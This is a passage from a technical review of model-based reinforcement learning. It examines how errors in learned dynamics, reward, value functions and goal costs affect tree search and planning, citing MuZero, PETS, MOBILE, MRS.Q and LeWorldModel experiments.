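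To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran tree search with the learned model and with the true one. With each model, they tried the agent's own policy prior and a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability and so doesn't steer the search. They also replaced the value function with random rollouts, in which the planner took random actions from each new state for a limited number of steps and added up the rewards. With the true model and the uniform prior, the planner therefore had no learned parts, which makes this a stricter both-true test than the one with Hamrick's agents.

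With the uniform prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but needed more simulations than search in the true model and never did as well.

The policy prior made the learned model more useful. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, an agent using both scored higher than the prior alone when given enough simulations, though the true model allowed a much larger improvement. In Breakout, more simulations also raised the score, but the learned model limited the gain, and the agent never scored higher than the prior alone.

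In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, replacing the prior with a uniform one reduced performance more with the learned model than with the true model, and extra simulations quickly made up for the loss only with the true model. A good prior speeds up any search by directing simulations to promising moves, but if that were its only benefit, removing it should reduce performance about equally with either model. The effect of the prior therefore depended on the model's accuracy, an interaction like the one between dynamics and reward.

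He and colleagues explain this by saying that the prior favours moves the agent often makes, and that the model is most accurate about those moves. In Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps, the model's prediction errors along the simulated paths were smaller with the policy prior than with the uniform one. The prior therefore keeps the search near familiar situations without any explicit estimate of where the model is wrong, but it also steers the search away from unfamiliar moves that might be better.

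The experiment probably makes the learned model look worse than it is in normal use. The planner could look ahead 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, but in training the dynamics function had been applied for only 10, 10 and 5 steps in a row. MuZero normally stops each simulation at the first new state and uses the value function from there. With the value function, planning did substantially better than the prior alone in all three games.

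### Averaging out errors in larger searches

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) later tested MuZero with much larger searches in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained agents with 16 simulations per move on 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and with 18 on Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They then varied the number of simulations at test time. The Go and Gomoku agents kept improving as the search grew, and the Pong agent achieved the best possible score at every search size. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance declined once the search reached thousands of simulations.

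The team also trained a network to turn hidden states back into pictures of the game. In the board games, the pictures stayed close to the real positions for the first few predicted steps and became blurred after about 20. In the Atari games, the pictures were less accurate and got worse with more predicted steps. The paddle in Breakout, the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong could become blurred, and the ball in Breakout was missing even from pictures of the current screen. More search did harm in two of the games where the model's predictions were less accurate.

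The search trees in Gomoku contained impossible positions, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or by playing on after one side had won. These did little damage, and the predicted values still matched the game's result for about 10 steps after it ended.

Guei and colleagues attribute this robustness partly to the way tree search averages values, so that an overestimate in one position can cancel an underestimate in another. In Go, the error of an average over 15 or 30 predicted steps was much smaller than the error of a single value. In Pong, averaging did not reduce the error because the model's errors tended to go in the same direction, but they stayed within a limited range. Errors that raise the value of every move equally do no harm, since they leave the order of the moves unchanged, but averaging does not remove an error that favours one bad move throughout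 its branch of the tree.

Averaging also helps explain why MuZero's usual search performed so much better than breadth-first search with the same value function. Averaging dilutes the largest overestimate with the other estimates, whereas taking the maximum selects it.

Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated prediction errors cause the decline in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. They did not repeat the search in the real games, so the value function could also be responsible. Hamrick's Ms. Pacman agents improved steadily with more search in the simulator, but those agents differed from Guei's, their searches stopped at 625 simulations, and the simulator gave them hidden information.

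### The simulator replaced the reward as well

The experiments with the real game do not show whether the learned model's faults lay in its dynamics or its rewards, because the game supplied both. Hamrick et al. note that breadth-first search with the simulator used no learned part except the value function, so the rewards must have come from the game. He et al. define the true return of a plan as the sum of the environment's rewards along its real transitions. AlphaZero's simulator supplies both the moves and the result of a finished game.

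These studies compare J(learned, learned, n) with J(true, true, n), in the notation of the four-combination design. They do not test true dynamics with learned reward or learned dynamics with true reward, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the loss comes from the dynamics and how much from the reward.

In Minipacman, searching with the simulator instead of the learned model reversed the decline, so the learned model caused it. The model may have predicted the wrong positions for the ghosts, or the right positions but the wrong number of points, and this result does not show which. Either error could lead a larger search to pursue a reward that the real game does not give.

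## Continuous control: agents that did no better, or failed, with exact dynamics

In Minipacman, searching with the real game stopped larger searches from hurting performance. Researchers can make a similar swap in continuous control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, because the physics engine that simulates the robot can also make the agent's predictions. Early results suggested that learned dynamics were the main limit on these agents' performance. In later experiments, some agents gained almost nothing from exact dynamics, and others failed completely with them.

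### Planners that depended on their dynamics

*Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2019) compared ten agents that learn their dynamics with planners that use the simulator itself, on 18 tasks. The planners all had the true reward formula. The two closest to each other both search with the cross-entropy method, but one plans in the simulator, while the other, PETS, predicts with an ensemble of networks that learn the dynamics separately. After PETS had a million steps of experience, the returns were as follows.

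| Task | Planning in the simulator | Planning with learned dynamics (PETS) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 14,777 | 2,876 |
| Walker2D | 7,720 | 1,932 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,232 | 288 |
| Ant (four legs) | 12,115 | 1,675 |

PETS achieved 9% to 25% of the simulator planner's return. It stopped improving after about 400,000 steps, so more data was not closing the gap. Wang and colleagues called this the dynamics bottleneck.

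This is close to a comparison of J(learned, true, n) with J(true, true, n), but the researchers tuned each planner's settings separately, so the dynamics were not the only difference. The HalfCheetah figure for the simulator is also unreliable, because its standard deviation over four runs was almost as large as its mean. On the other three tasks, the gap is much larger than the variation between runs.

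Even in this benchmark, some tasks showed no bottleneck. The two planners scored 199.9 and 199.5 on Cart-Pole. On Mountain Car they scored −58.0 and −57.9, while Soft Actor-Critic, an agent with no dynamics model, scored 52.6. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to build momentum. The reward is the car's position, so backing away lowers the reward at first. Exact dynamics did not help the planner find this manoeuvre.

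*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) made a cleaner swap by tuning one planner on the simulator and keeping its settings fixed when learned dynamics replaced the simulator. The networks learned from 500 recorded episodes ranging from random movement to expert performance. On four of five tasks, the planner scored only slightly lower with the learned dynamics. It failed on the fifth, a humanoid, because it found actions that the network wrongly predicted would make the body float in mid-air.

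Lower prediction error did not always improve planning. When Lutter and colleagues trained the networks to predict longer sequences, the error on test data kept falling, but with very long training sequences the planner's reward dropped on two tasks. The average error on test data can be low even when the model is inaccurate in the places the planner searches.

### Small gains when the dynamics only help with training

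These planners rely on the dynamics throughout a long plan. Many other agents act directly from a learned policy and use the dynamics only during training, to improve the value function used to train the policy. This value function is usually Q(s, a), the estimated future reward from taking action a in state s.

One such method is *value expansion*. To estimate a state's value, the agent predicts some steps ahead under its current policy and combines the predicted rewards with the estimated value of the last state, as a planner does to score a plan. The predicted rewards replace part of the value function's estimate, so a longer rollout with accurate dynamics should give a better result.

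Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving Soft Actor-Critic either the simulator or learned dynamics on five control tasks, and found nearly the same learning curves. The extended version, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), reports that the largest average gain from exact dynamics was about 20% of final performance, when the longer estimates trained the value function. When the estimates trained the policy directly, exact dynamics did not improve final performance, and learning was slightly slower than with learned dynamics.

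Even with the simulator, performance peaked at rollouts of five steps or fewer, although the researchers tried up to 30. On four small video games, value expansion with exact dynamics did not help at all.

One likely reason is that the value function was already good enough. Palenicek and colleagues found that the average estimate hardly changed with rollout length, so there was little error for exact predictions to correct. Longer rollouts made individual estimates more variable because the policy chooses actions partly at random, but removing that randomness or averaging over many rollouts barely changed the results.

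Training the policy directly on the estimates caused another problem. The agent follows derivatives back through every predicted step to calculate how a small change in each action would affect the final score. On HalfCheetah, these derivatives became extremely large with 3-step rollouts in the simulator, but in the learned dynamics they became that large only with 20-step rollouts, so the simulator's exact predictions gave the agent a less usable training signal.

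The contrast with Wang's planners suggests that the benefit of exact dynamics depends on how much an agent's estimates rely on the dynamics. PETS scores a plan entirely from predicted outcomes. With value expansion, most of the estimate usually comes from the value function, and an error in the dynamics affects only the first few steps.

Palenicek and colleagues left out agents that train on simulated experience as if it were real, because they considered it obvious that a perfect model would benefit such agents. But a study of agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings found the opposite.

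### Exact dynamics that made agents collapse

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded experience without acting in the real environment during training. Model-based methods first train a dynamics model on the recordings. They then start from recorded states, let the current policy act for a few steps in the model, and train the policy and value function on the results. These rollouts are short because prediction errors build up with each step.

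The methods also penalize the agent where the dynamics model is uncertain. They usually measure this uncertainty by how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. The usual justification is that the agent would otherwise exploit errors in the model. If model errors were the only problem, exact dynamics should make the penalty unnecessary and improve the agent.

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true one. The table shows the results for MOBILE, a leading offline model-based method, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained agent, "mixed" ones come from its whole training history, and "medium-expert" ones combine the medium recordings with an expert's.

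| Robot and recordings | Learned model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

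Performance mostly held up on Halfcheetah, but it collapsed on the walker with all three datasets and on the hopper with two. Other methods that penalize model uncertainty would give the same results, because with exact dynamics their penalties are all zero and they become the same algorithm.

### States that the agent reaches but never learns about

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short rollouts. The agent learns values with the update

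Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. The update changes the value on the left, using the value on the right as part of its target. A state's value is therefore reliable only if the state also appears on the left in other updates, where its own value can be corrected.

For example, an agent might move along a corridor of numbered positions, going one position left or right with each action. The recordings cover positions 0 to 10, and rollouts last five steps. An agent that starts at 10 and keeps moving right reaches 15 on its last step. No rollout can reach 15 earlier, so the agent never tries an action from there. Position 15 is an *edge-of-reach* state, which some policy can reach on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach sooner.

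Position 14 is different, because the agent can reach it in four steps and use its fifth to move to 15. The update for that move sets the value at 14 partly from the value at 15, which no update corrects. If the value at 15 is 50 too high and γ is 0.99, the value of moving right from 14 becomes 49.5 too high. The error passes back along the corridor in the same way and is still about 47.5 at position 10.

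The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest values, so it favors overestimates, even though random errors would also make some values too low. A single network computes all the values, so raising the value at 14 tends to raise the value at 15. That raises the target for 14 again, and the values can grow without limit.

On Walker2d with medium-expert recordings, values rose above 10 billion when Sims and colleagues trained the agent with learned dynamics and no penalty. At γ = 0.99, values that high would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the agent's rewards in the learned model averaged 3.96 per step, the same as in the true environment. Overoptimistic reward predictions therefore could not explain the increase.

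The researchers tested their explanation in a simple environment where a point moves around a plane. The agent had the exact dynamics, but its rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its performance improved for about 25 rounds of training, then got worse as the policy moved towards unfamiliar states. By the end, the policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. When the researchers repeated the training with correct values filled in only at the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of all states, the agent learned the task.

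They did not run this control on Hopper or Walker2d, where correct values are much harder to obtain. Instead, they trained ten value functions (30 for one dataset) and used the lowest of their estimates in each update. The estimates tend to be similar on states where the functions were trained and to differ on edge-of-reach states, so using the lowest mainly reduces the values of edge-of-reach states. With the true model, this method scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets, at most 12 points below its score with the learned model.

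This supports the edge-of-reach explanation for the robots, but less specifically than the control on the plane does, because taking the lowest estimate also reduces overestimation from other causes. The researchers also changed one of the method's settings when they switched to the true model.

### One replacement, several changes

Replacing the learned model with exact dynamics also removed the uncertainty penalty, and the training runs without a penalty show that this matters more than the change in dynamics. With learned dynamics and a penalty, the agent did well on Walker2d. Without the penalty, it did badly with both learned and exact dynamics, and its values exploded with learned dynamics. Removing the penalty was therefore enough to cause the failure, so the collapse does not show that accurate dynamics are harmful.

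None of the experiments combined exact dynamics with a penalty. Researchers could do this by running the rollouts in the simulator and still calculating the penalty from the learned ensemble's disagreement. If the agent then did well, the loss of the penalty would fully explain the collapse.

Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties, which were designed to guard against model errors, worked because they discouraged the agent from going to edge-of-reach states. Those states tend to lie far from the recordings, as do the states where the networks disagree. In three datasets, the penalty of one popular method, MOPO, correlated with the disagreement among the value functions at 0.27 to 0.49. These moderate correlations are consistent with the argument.

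The replacement may also have changed the reward, because in these methods a single model predicts both the next state and the reward. The researchers ran a graded version of the swap on Walker2d, gradually moving the predicted next states and rewards together towards the true ones, and MOPO failed as the model became more accurate. This result does not separate the effect of better dynamics from that of better rewards. MOPO's penalty also shrank along with the model's error.

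The rollout length, by contrast, stayed the same when it arguably should have changed. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) explains that longer rollouts accumulate more prediction error, while shorter ones rely more on a biased value function. Exact dynamics have no prediction error, so the agent no longer had that reason to keep its rollouts short, and the short rollouts were causing the problem.

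*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) treats edge-of-reach overestimation as a separate problem from model error and proposes longer rollouts to reduce the overestimation. The value estimate at the end of an H-step rollout is multiplied by γ^H in the estimate at the start, and so is its error. At γ = 0.99, 95% of that error remains after 5 steps, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300. Long rollouts need accurate dynamics, so the method adapts their length.

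The collapse also depends on the agent being offline. An agent that can act in the real environment will visit some of the states it overrates and learn their actual values. So Palenicek and colleagues' assumption that a perfect model helps agents trained on simulated experience may still hold for many online agents.

In these experiments, as in Hamrick's breadth-first searches, errors in the value function were enough to make an agent with exact dynamics and rewards fail. The experiments changed how the agents trained and did not vary the search budget. The trained agent acts directly from its policy, without searching, so the results do not show how more search at decision time would affect its performance.

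### Search that harmed an agent with accurate dynamics

Chang and colleagues studied search more directly, using two agents with similar designs. TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead before each action and uses a value function to estimate the return after that. MR.Q also learns to predict the next state, but only to help it learn a useful representation of the current one. It chooses actions directly from its policy, without searching.

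The researchers added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. The search is a variant of the cross-entropy method with six rounds of 512 action sequences, of which 24 come from the learned policy. Across 17 tasks, search made MR.Q worse on 16 and TD-MPC2 better on 12. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, search reduced MR.Q's score from 868 to 111 out of 1,000.

Less accurate dynamics do not seem to explain the difference. Over the three steps of the search, MR.Q's prediction error was lower than TD-MPC2's on 13 of the 17 tasks. The two agents encode states differently, so the researchers changed MR.Q's encoder to put the errors on a similar scale.

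This evidence is weaker than a component swap would be. The researchers measured errors only on actions the trained agents took, but a search also considers many actions the agent would never take. Two models can be equally accurate on the first kind of action and differ on the second, and Lutter's results show that average prediction error can be a poor guide to how well a model works for planning. Running both searches in the simulator would test more directly whether the dynamics were the cause.

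Chang and colleagues instead blame overestimated values. During training, the search chose the actions that MR.Q took in the environment, so the value function learned from those actions. But the value function's update uses Q(s′, π(s′)), the value of the action the policy would choose. When the search and the policy choose differently, the update relies on values for actions that are rare in the data. This resembles the edge-of-reach problem, except that the agent lacks experience of certain actions rather than certain states.

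To measure the overestimation, the researchers returned the simulator to states the trained agents had visited and ran each agent from there to the end of the episode 100 times. They compared the average return with the value function's estimate. Adding search to MR.Q increased overestimation on nearly every task. Ant, the only task where search helped, had the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 also overestimated most on the tasks where search hurt its performance.

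Overestimated values matter a great deal in such a short search. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the total is 100, and the first three steps contribute only 2.97. The value function supplies the other 97%, so most of each plan's score would be a learned estimate even if the dynamics and immediate rewards were exact. Plans differ less in their later rewards than that percentage suggests, since they all start from the same state, but a modest error in the value function can still outweigh three steps of real reward.

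The remedy is much like the one Sims and colleagues used offline. Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and took the lowest estimate, both in the training updates and when scoring the end of each plan:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ min(Q₁(s′, π(s′)), …, Q₁₀(s′, π(s′))).

The resulting agent is called MRS.Q. The table gives average scores on four sets of tasks. A Gym score of 1 matches TD3, an older agent, and the other scores are in thousands of points.

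| Tasks | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The lower estimates made search useful on three of the four sets. On the fourth, the Control Suite, they recovered most of the performance lost to search, but the agent still did slightly better without search. Even without the lower estimates, search had helped MR.Q on the humanoids with hands.

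MRS.Q differs from MR.Q in a few other settings, so the table alone does not show that the ten value functions caused the difference in performance. But in a further test that changed only the number of value functions, reducing it from ten to two lowered the Gym score by 0.63. Using five lowered the score by 0.37, and using 20 did not raise it. This is good evidence that overestimation was a large part of the problem.

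Like the offline experiments, this one changed the agent's training, because the agent also used search to collect its training data. It compares an agent that always searches with one that never does, so it does not show how a trained agent would perform if it searched with 1,000 sequences instead of 500.

### Searching too deep with perfect parts

Search can also fail when the agent's dynamics, rewards and value function are all exact. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and every other action sends it to a dead end it cannot leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain. The agent samples m random sequences of n actions and picks the one with the highest score.

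A sequence scores above zero only if every action in it is the right one. With A possible actions, a random sequence has a 1 in Aⁿ chance of this, so the chance that at least one of the m sequences succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m.

With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, the chance is about 0.63 at a depth of 3, 0.10 at a depth of 4, 0.01 at a depth of 5, and 1 in 10 million at a depth of 10. The agent would need 10 billion sequences to bring the chance at a depth of 10 back to 0.63. Further rounds of the cross-entropy method would not help much either, because when every sequence scores zero, the scores give the planner no information about where to search next.

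In this example, a larger budget always helps and only greater depth hurts. Looking one step ahead would solve the problem, because the exact value function is positive for the right action and zero for all others. The example is deliberately harsh, since most real tasks reward partial success and most planners take some candidates from a learned policy.

Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect on simulated robots. Making plans longer while keeping the number of candidates fixed lowered the return more often than it raised it, even when the planner used the simulator. Plans of 20 to 40 steps worked best. They suggest that the number of possible plans grows so quickly with depth that a fixed number of candidates covers too few of them. TD-MPC2 and MRS.Q avoid this problem by looking only three steps ahead, but the value function then determines most of a plan's score.

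## LeWorldModel: exact and learned prediction crossed with two goal costs

In the MuZero experiments, the simulator replaced both the dynamics and the reward, and several of the continuous-control experiments kept a learned value function after the swap. LeWorldModel avoids both problems. Maes and colleagues designed it to plan towards a goal image without a reward, value function or policy prior, and its prediction is separate from its goal cost, so researchers can replace either alone. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, Zunzhi You and colleagues at the University of Sydney tested exact and learned prediction with both the original goal cost and a better one, which stood in for the true reward.

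### How LeWorldModel chooses a plan

LeWorldModel consists of two networks. The encoder turns a camera image into a vector z of 192 numbers. The predictor takes the latest vectors and actions and outputs a prediction ẑ of the next vector. Maes and colleagues train the two together on recorded images and actions, and the training minimises

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × (a penalty on vectors that do not follow a bell-shaped distribution).

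The first term is the prediction error. On its own it has a useless solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector and the predictor is always right. The second term prevents this by keeping the vectors spread out, and λ sets its weight.

To plan, the agent encodes the goal image as a vector g, predicts the final vector q for each candidate action sequence, and applies the squared-distance goal cost:

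C(q, g) = ‖q − g‖².

In the Sydney experiments, each plan covers 25 actions, which the predictor processes in five steps of five actions each. The search uses the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. The agent then executes all 25 actions and plans again.

This cost is a good guide only if the vectors get closer together as the agent gets closer to the goal. Neither term in the training loss ensures that, because the first concerns only consecutive moments and the second concerns the vectors' overall spread.

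### Where the original cost misleads

You's team checked the cost on TwoRoom, a task where a dot must move from one room to another through a doorway. The dot's position fully determines the image, so they could place the dot at each of 1,882 positions, encode each image and map the cost over the whole floor.

For one goal, they compared the cost with the length of the shortest walkable path. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the two ranked positions almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but over the whole floor the correlation was −0.17. The maps also contain regions far from the goal where the cost is lower than in their surroundings, and an agent that enters one tends to stay there. In three failed runs, the agent stopped at positions with costs in the lowest 3%, 5% and 30% on the map. It was still 83 to 109 pixels from the goal by the shortest path, and success requires getting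 within 16 pixels.

The vectors do contain the dot's position. When the researchers drew two-dimensional maps of them using only each vector's nearest neighbours, the maps reproduced the layout of the rooms. Maps that tried to preserve all straight-line distances folded the rooms onto themselves. Similarly, two points on adjacent turns of a rolled-up sheet of paper are close through the air but far apart along the paper.

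The team therefore built a cost that measures distance along the sheet. They encoded 5,000 training images and linked two of them whenever each was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The new cost is the shortest route through these links:

C(q, g) = min over i and j of ‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖.

Here vᵢ is one of the four training vectors nearest the predicted outcome, vⱼ is one of the four nearest the goal, and Dᵢⱼ is the length of the shortest route between them. When q and g are already close neighbours, the cost is the straight-line distance. The encoder, predictor and planner stay the same.

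With learned prediction, the path cost raised success from 27% to 95% on TwoRoom when the goal was 75 steps away. For goals 100 steps away, success rose from 81% to 100% on Reacher (a two-jointed arm), from 35% to 51% on Cube (a robot arm that moves a cube) and from 13% to 28% on PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into position). Each figure is an average over 300 problems and three planner seeds.

Most of this gain comes from following the route. The path cost could also help by discouraging predictions that resemble nothing in the training data, where planners often exploit prediction errors, because the first leg, from q to the nearest training vector, is long for such predictions. To separate the two effects, the team kept the first and last legs but replaced Dᵢⱼ with the straight-line distance between the same two training vectors. Success on TwoRoom at 75 steps fell from 95% to 41%. On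 Cube at 100 steps it was 33%, slightly lower than with the original cost.

The path cost is better than the original, but it can also be wrong, because it relies on the learned encoder and a sample of images rather than the true reward. When the team used 2,500 images instead of 5,000, one link passed through the wall between the rooms, and success at 75 steps fell from 96% to 73% on the same problems. The smaller sample also changed other links, so the one through the wall may not explain the whole drop.

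### The crossed experiment

To compute the exact dynamics, You's team copied the environment's current state into a second simulator, ran each candidate's 25 actions there, rendered the final image and encoded it with LeWorldModel's encoder. On PushT, copying the state does not fully restore the physics, so the second simulator replayed the episode from the start. Because one plan takes 9,000 such runs, the team used only 100 problems per setting and one planner seed, and left out Reacher.

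The table gives success rates in percent. "Steps to goal" is the number of steps between the start and the goal in their source recording. The agent may take up to twice as many. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the result of applying the interaction formula from the four-combination design to the other four columns, with the path cost in place of the true reward.

| Task | Steps to goal | Learned prediction, original cost | Exact prediction, original cost | Learned prediction, path cost | Exact prediction, path cost | Interaction (points) |
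|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 92 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| TwoRoom | 50 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 | 11 |
| Cube | 25 | 44 | 56 | 59 | 76 | 5 |
| Cube | 50 | 44 | 52 | 53 | 71 | 10 |
| Cube | 100 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 | 17 |
| PushT | 25 | 90 | 94 | 88 | 95 | 3 |
| PushT | 50 | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 | 8 |
| PushT | 100 | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 | 9 |

The calculation is 74 − 50 − 38 + 31 = 17 for Cube at 100 steps and 100 − 94 − 19 + 24 = 11 for TwoRoom at 75 steps.

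On TwoRoom, the original goal cost causes nearly all the failures. Planning with learned prediction and the path cost solves at least 94% of the problems, while planning with exact prediction and the original cost solves as few as 19%. On Cube and the longer PushT problems, learned prediction and the original cost both contribute to the failures.

On Cube at 100 steps, exact prediction adds 7 points with the original cost but 24 with the path cost, so a single swap can hide much of its effect. As in the invented example, the order of the repairs determines how much of the 43-point gap between the worst and best combinations is attributed to each part. If prediction is corrected first, it accounts for 7 points and the cost for 36. If the cost is corrected first, it accounts for 19 points and prediction for 24.

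These numbers are imprecise. You's team gives a 95% interval of 15 to 33 points for the 24-point gain on Cube, and the interaction is that gain minus a second uncertain one. Results also vary with the planner's random seed. On the same 100 Cube problems, learned prediction with the original cost averaged 35% over three seeds, not 31%. The 17 points could easily be off by several, and the smallest interactions may well be zero. But all nine are positive, which is better evidence that the two faults overlap than any single interaction.

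Even with exact prediction and the path cost, 26% of the Cube problems and 64% of the PushT problems remain unsolved at 100 steps. You's team suspects that physical contact is the cause. An image of a gripper a few millimetres from the cube looks much like an image of a gripper holding it, so the encoder may give the two images neighbouring vectors, but only the second gripper can lift the cube. The experiment still uses the learned encoder, so a mistake of this kind counts as an error in the cost even when the prediction is perfect.

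Short plans may also contribute. A plan covers only 25 steps, so when the goal is 100 steps away, the cost can only score partial progress. Alrasheed and colleagues had the same problem with a robot arm and exact dynamics. When they moved the target closer, 165 paired trials changed from failure to success and none changed from success to failure. Longer plans also reduced failures with distant targets.

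### Why exact prediction lowered success on TwoRoom

With the original cost, replacing learned prediction with exact prediction reduced success on TwoRoom by 8, 7 and 5 points at the three distances. At 25 steps, learned prediction solved 11 problems that exact prediction did not, and the reverse was true of 3. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so this setting alone is not conclusive. But success also fell at the other two distances, and a second research group found a drop of 2.2 points in a larger test.

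In the 11 lost problems, the agent with exact prediction stopped beside the doorway, 32 to 68 pixels from the goal. These are among the cases described earlier where a step straight towards the goal raises the cost, so a planner using the true costs kept the agent where it was.

Learned prediction gets some of these outcomes slightly wrong. You's team suggests, only as a possible explanation, that these errors sometimes gave a plan that moved towards the goal a lower cost than one that stayed put, which led the agent out of the false low-cost region. Comparing the predicted and true costs of the plans that got the agent past the doorway would test this directly.

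The path cost has no such trap on these problems, so exact prediction did not lower the success rate. With this cost and exact prediction, the agent solved all 300 TwoRoom problems, including 6 in which learned prediction had left it stuck against the wall beside the doorway.

### More search brought a plateau

You's team also varied the search budget, using learned prediction and the longest distance on each task. They tried 60 to 1,200 candidates per round, or 0.2 to 4 times the usual number, and kept the share of elites and the number of rounds constant. With the original cost, quadrupling the usual number of candidates raised success by at most 3.2 points on any task. Success did not collapse, but it levelled off far below what the path cost achieved with the usual budget.

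False low-cost regions would produce such a plateau. If most candidates lead into one, sampling more of them mainly locates that region's lowest point more precisely. The agent fails with either sample size, so its success rate stays low but doesn't fall further.

The crossed experiment therefore explains why success is low at one search budget, but not why it would decline with more search, because the budget sweep showed no large decline and did not include exact prediction.

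A much smaller experiment found a slight decline. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, used LeWorldModel on PushT with a planner that improves one plan step by step. Chen varied the number of improvements at one decision but not at later ones. With 4, 8 and 12 improvements, the agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 runs. Both additional failures, one for each of two versions of the predictor, occurred in the single scene described earlier, so they are too little evidence for a general decline.

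### Whether the search or the cost was at fault

Baoqi Gao and colleagues reached a different diagnosis in *IMWM*. When they likewise replaced learned prediction with exact prediction, success fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom and rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube. They kept the original cost and the same search budget, and ran 600 episodes per task.

The results agree in direction, and roughly in size, with those You's team found at 25 steps. Gao's higher success rate on Cube probably reflects the choice of problems. LeWorldModel's original test draws starts and goals at random, and in 38% of its Cube problems the cube already starts close enough to the goal. You's team removed these problems. When they went back to the original test, LeWorldModel's success rate rose from 48% to 68%, close to Gao's 66.2%.

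Gao's team blamed the search because most failed episodes on Cube, and 86 of the 87 on TwoRoom, had no working candidate at either recorded planning step. They also argue that the cost nearly always ranked a working candidate first when there was one, as it did in 99.6% of such recorded sets on TwoRoom and 95.6% on Cube.

The strength of this evidence depends on when the researchers recorded the candidates, because the cost steers the search. The first round is random, so a lack of working plans there would suggest that the search is at fault. By the last round, the search has used the cost to select elites 29 times, so a misleading cost could have removed every working plan from the sample.

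Gao's team does not state the round, but it seems to have been a late one. In the sets that contained any working candidates, 93% to 95% of all candidates worked. Random action sequences would rarely succeed that often on a task that requires finding a doorway.

A similar experiment with other world models supports this inference. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed every candidate from the last round of a search on Wall, the two-room task that Tian and colleagues used. Among the sets with at least one working plan, the share of working plans was 11% after a small search of 5 rounds with 64 candidates, and about 85% after 30 rounds with 300 candidates. A long search that succeeds therefore ends with mostly working plans.

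If the candidates did come from a late round, neither of Gao's observations distinguishes between the two explanations. After many rounds, the candidates are variations on one plan, so when that plan fails, most or all of them are likely to fail too, whether the search was too small or the cost steered it toward a bad plan. The ranking result of 95.6% on Cube is also hardly better than chance, because a random choice from a set where 93% to 95% of the candidates work would succeed 93% to 95% of the time.

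Gao's team supports its diagnosis with a theorem as well. Suppose a plan consists of m numbers between 0 and 1, and only plans within a distance ε of one hidden target succeed. A planner that tests n plans and then executes one succeeds with a probability of at most

(n + 1) × c × εᵐ,

where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. For plans of two numbers with ε = 0.001, a budget of 9,000 gives a chance of at most 2.8%. Better prediction does not help, because the bound already assumes perfect prediction.

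The proof assumes that every failing plan has the same cost, so the cost can't guide the search until a plan happens to hit the target. LeWorldModel's cost varies between failing plans, so it does guide the search, though on TwoRoom sometimes in the wrong direction. The theorem shows that a search can fail even with a perfectly accurate cost, but it does not show that this happened here.

The crossed experiment is a more direct test. You's team kept exact prediction and the same number of candidates and rounds, and changed only the cost. Success on TwoRoom at 25 steps rose from 84% to 100%, so the search budget was large enough to find working plans when the cost guided the search towards them. The two groups used different problems and separately trained models, but their success rates with exact prediction and the original cost were almost the same, at 84% and 85.5%.

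Gao's own experiments include a similar result. The method adds a second score, trained on demonstrations to identify which actions suit a given start and goal. On TwoRoom, with learned prediction and the usual random start to the search, success was 87.7% with the original cost, 96.2% with the new score alone and 98.8% with the two combined. Only the cost changed, and the budget stayed the same.

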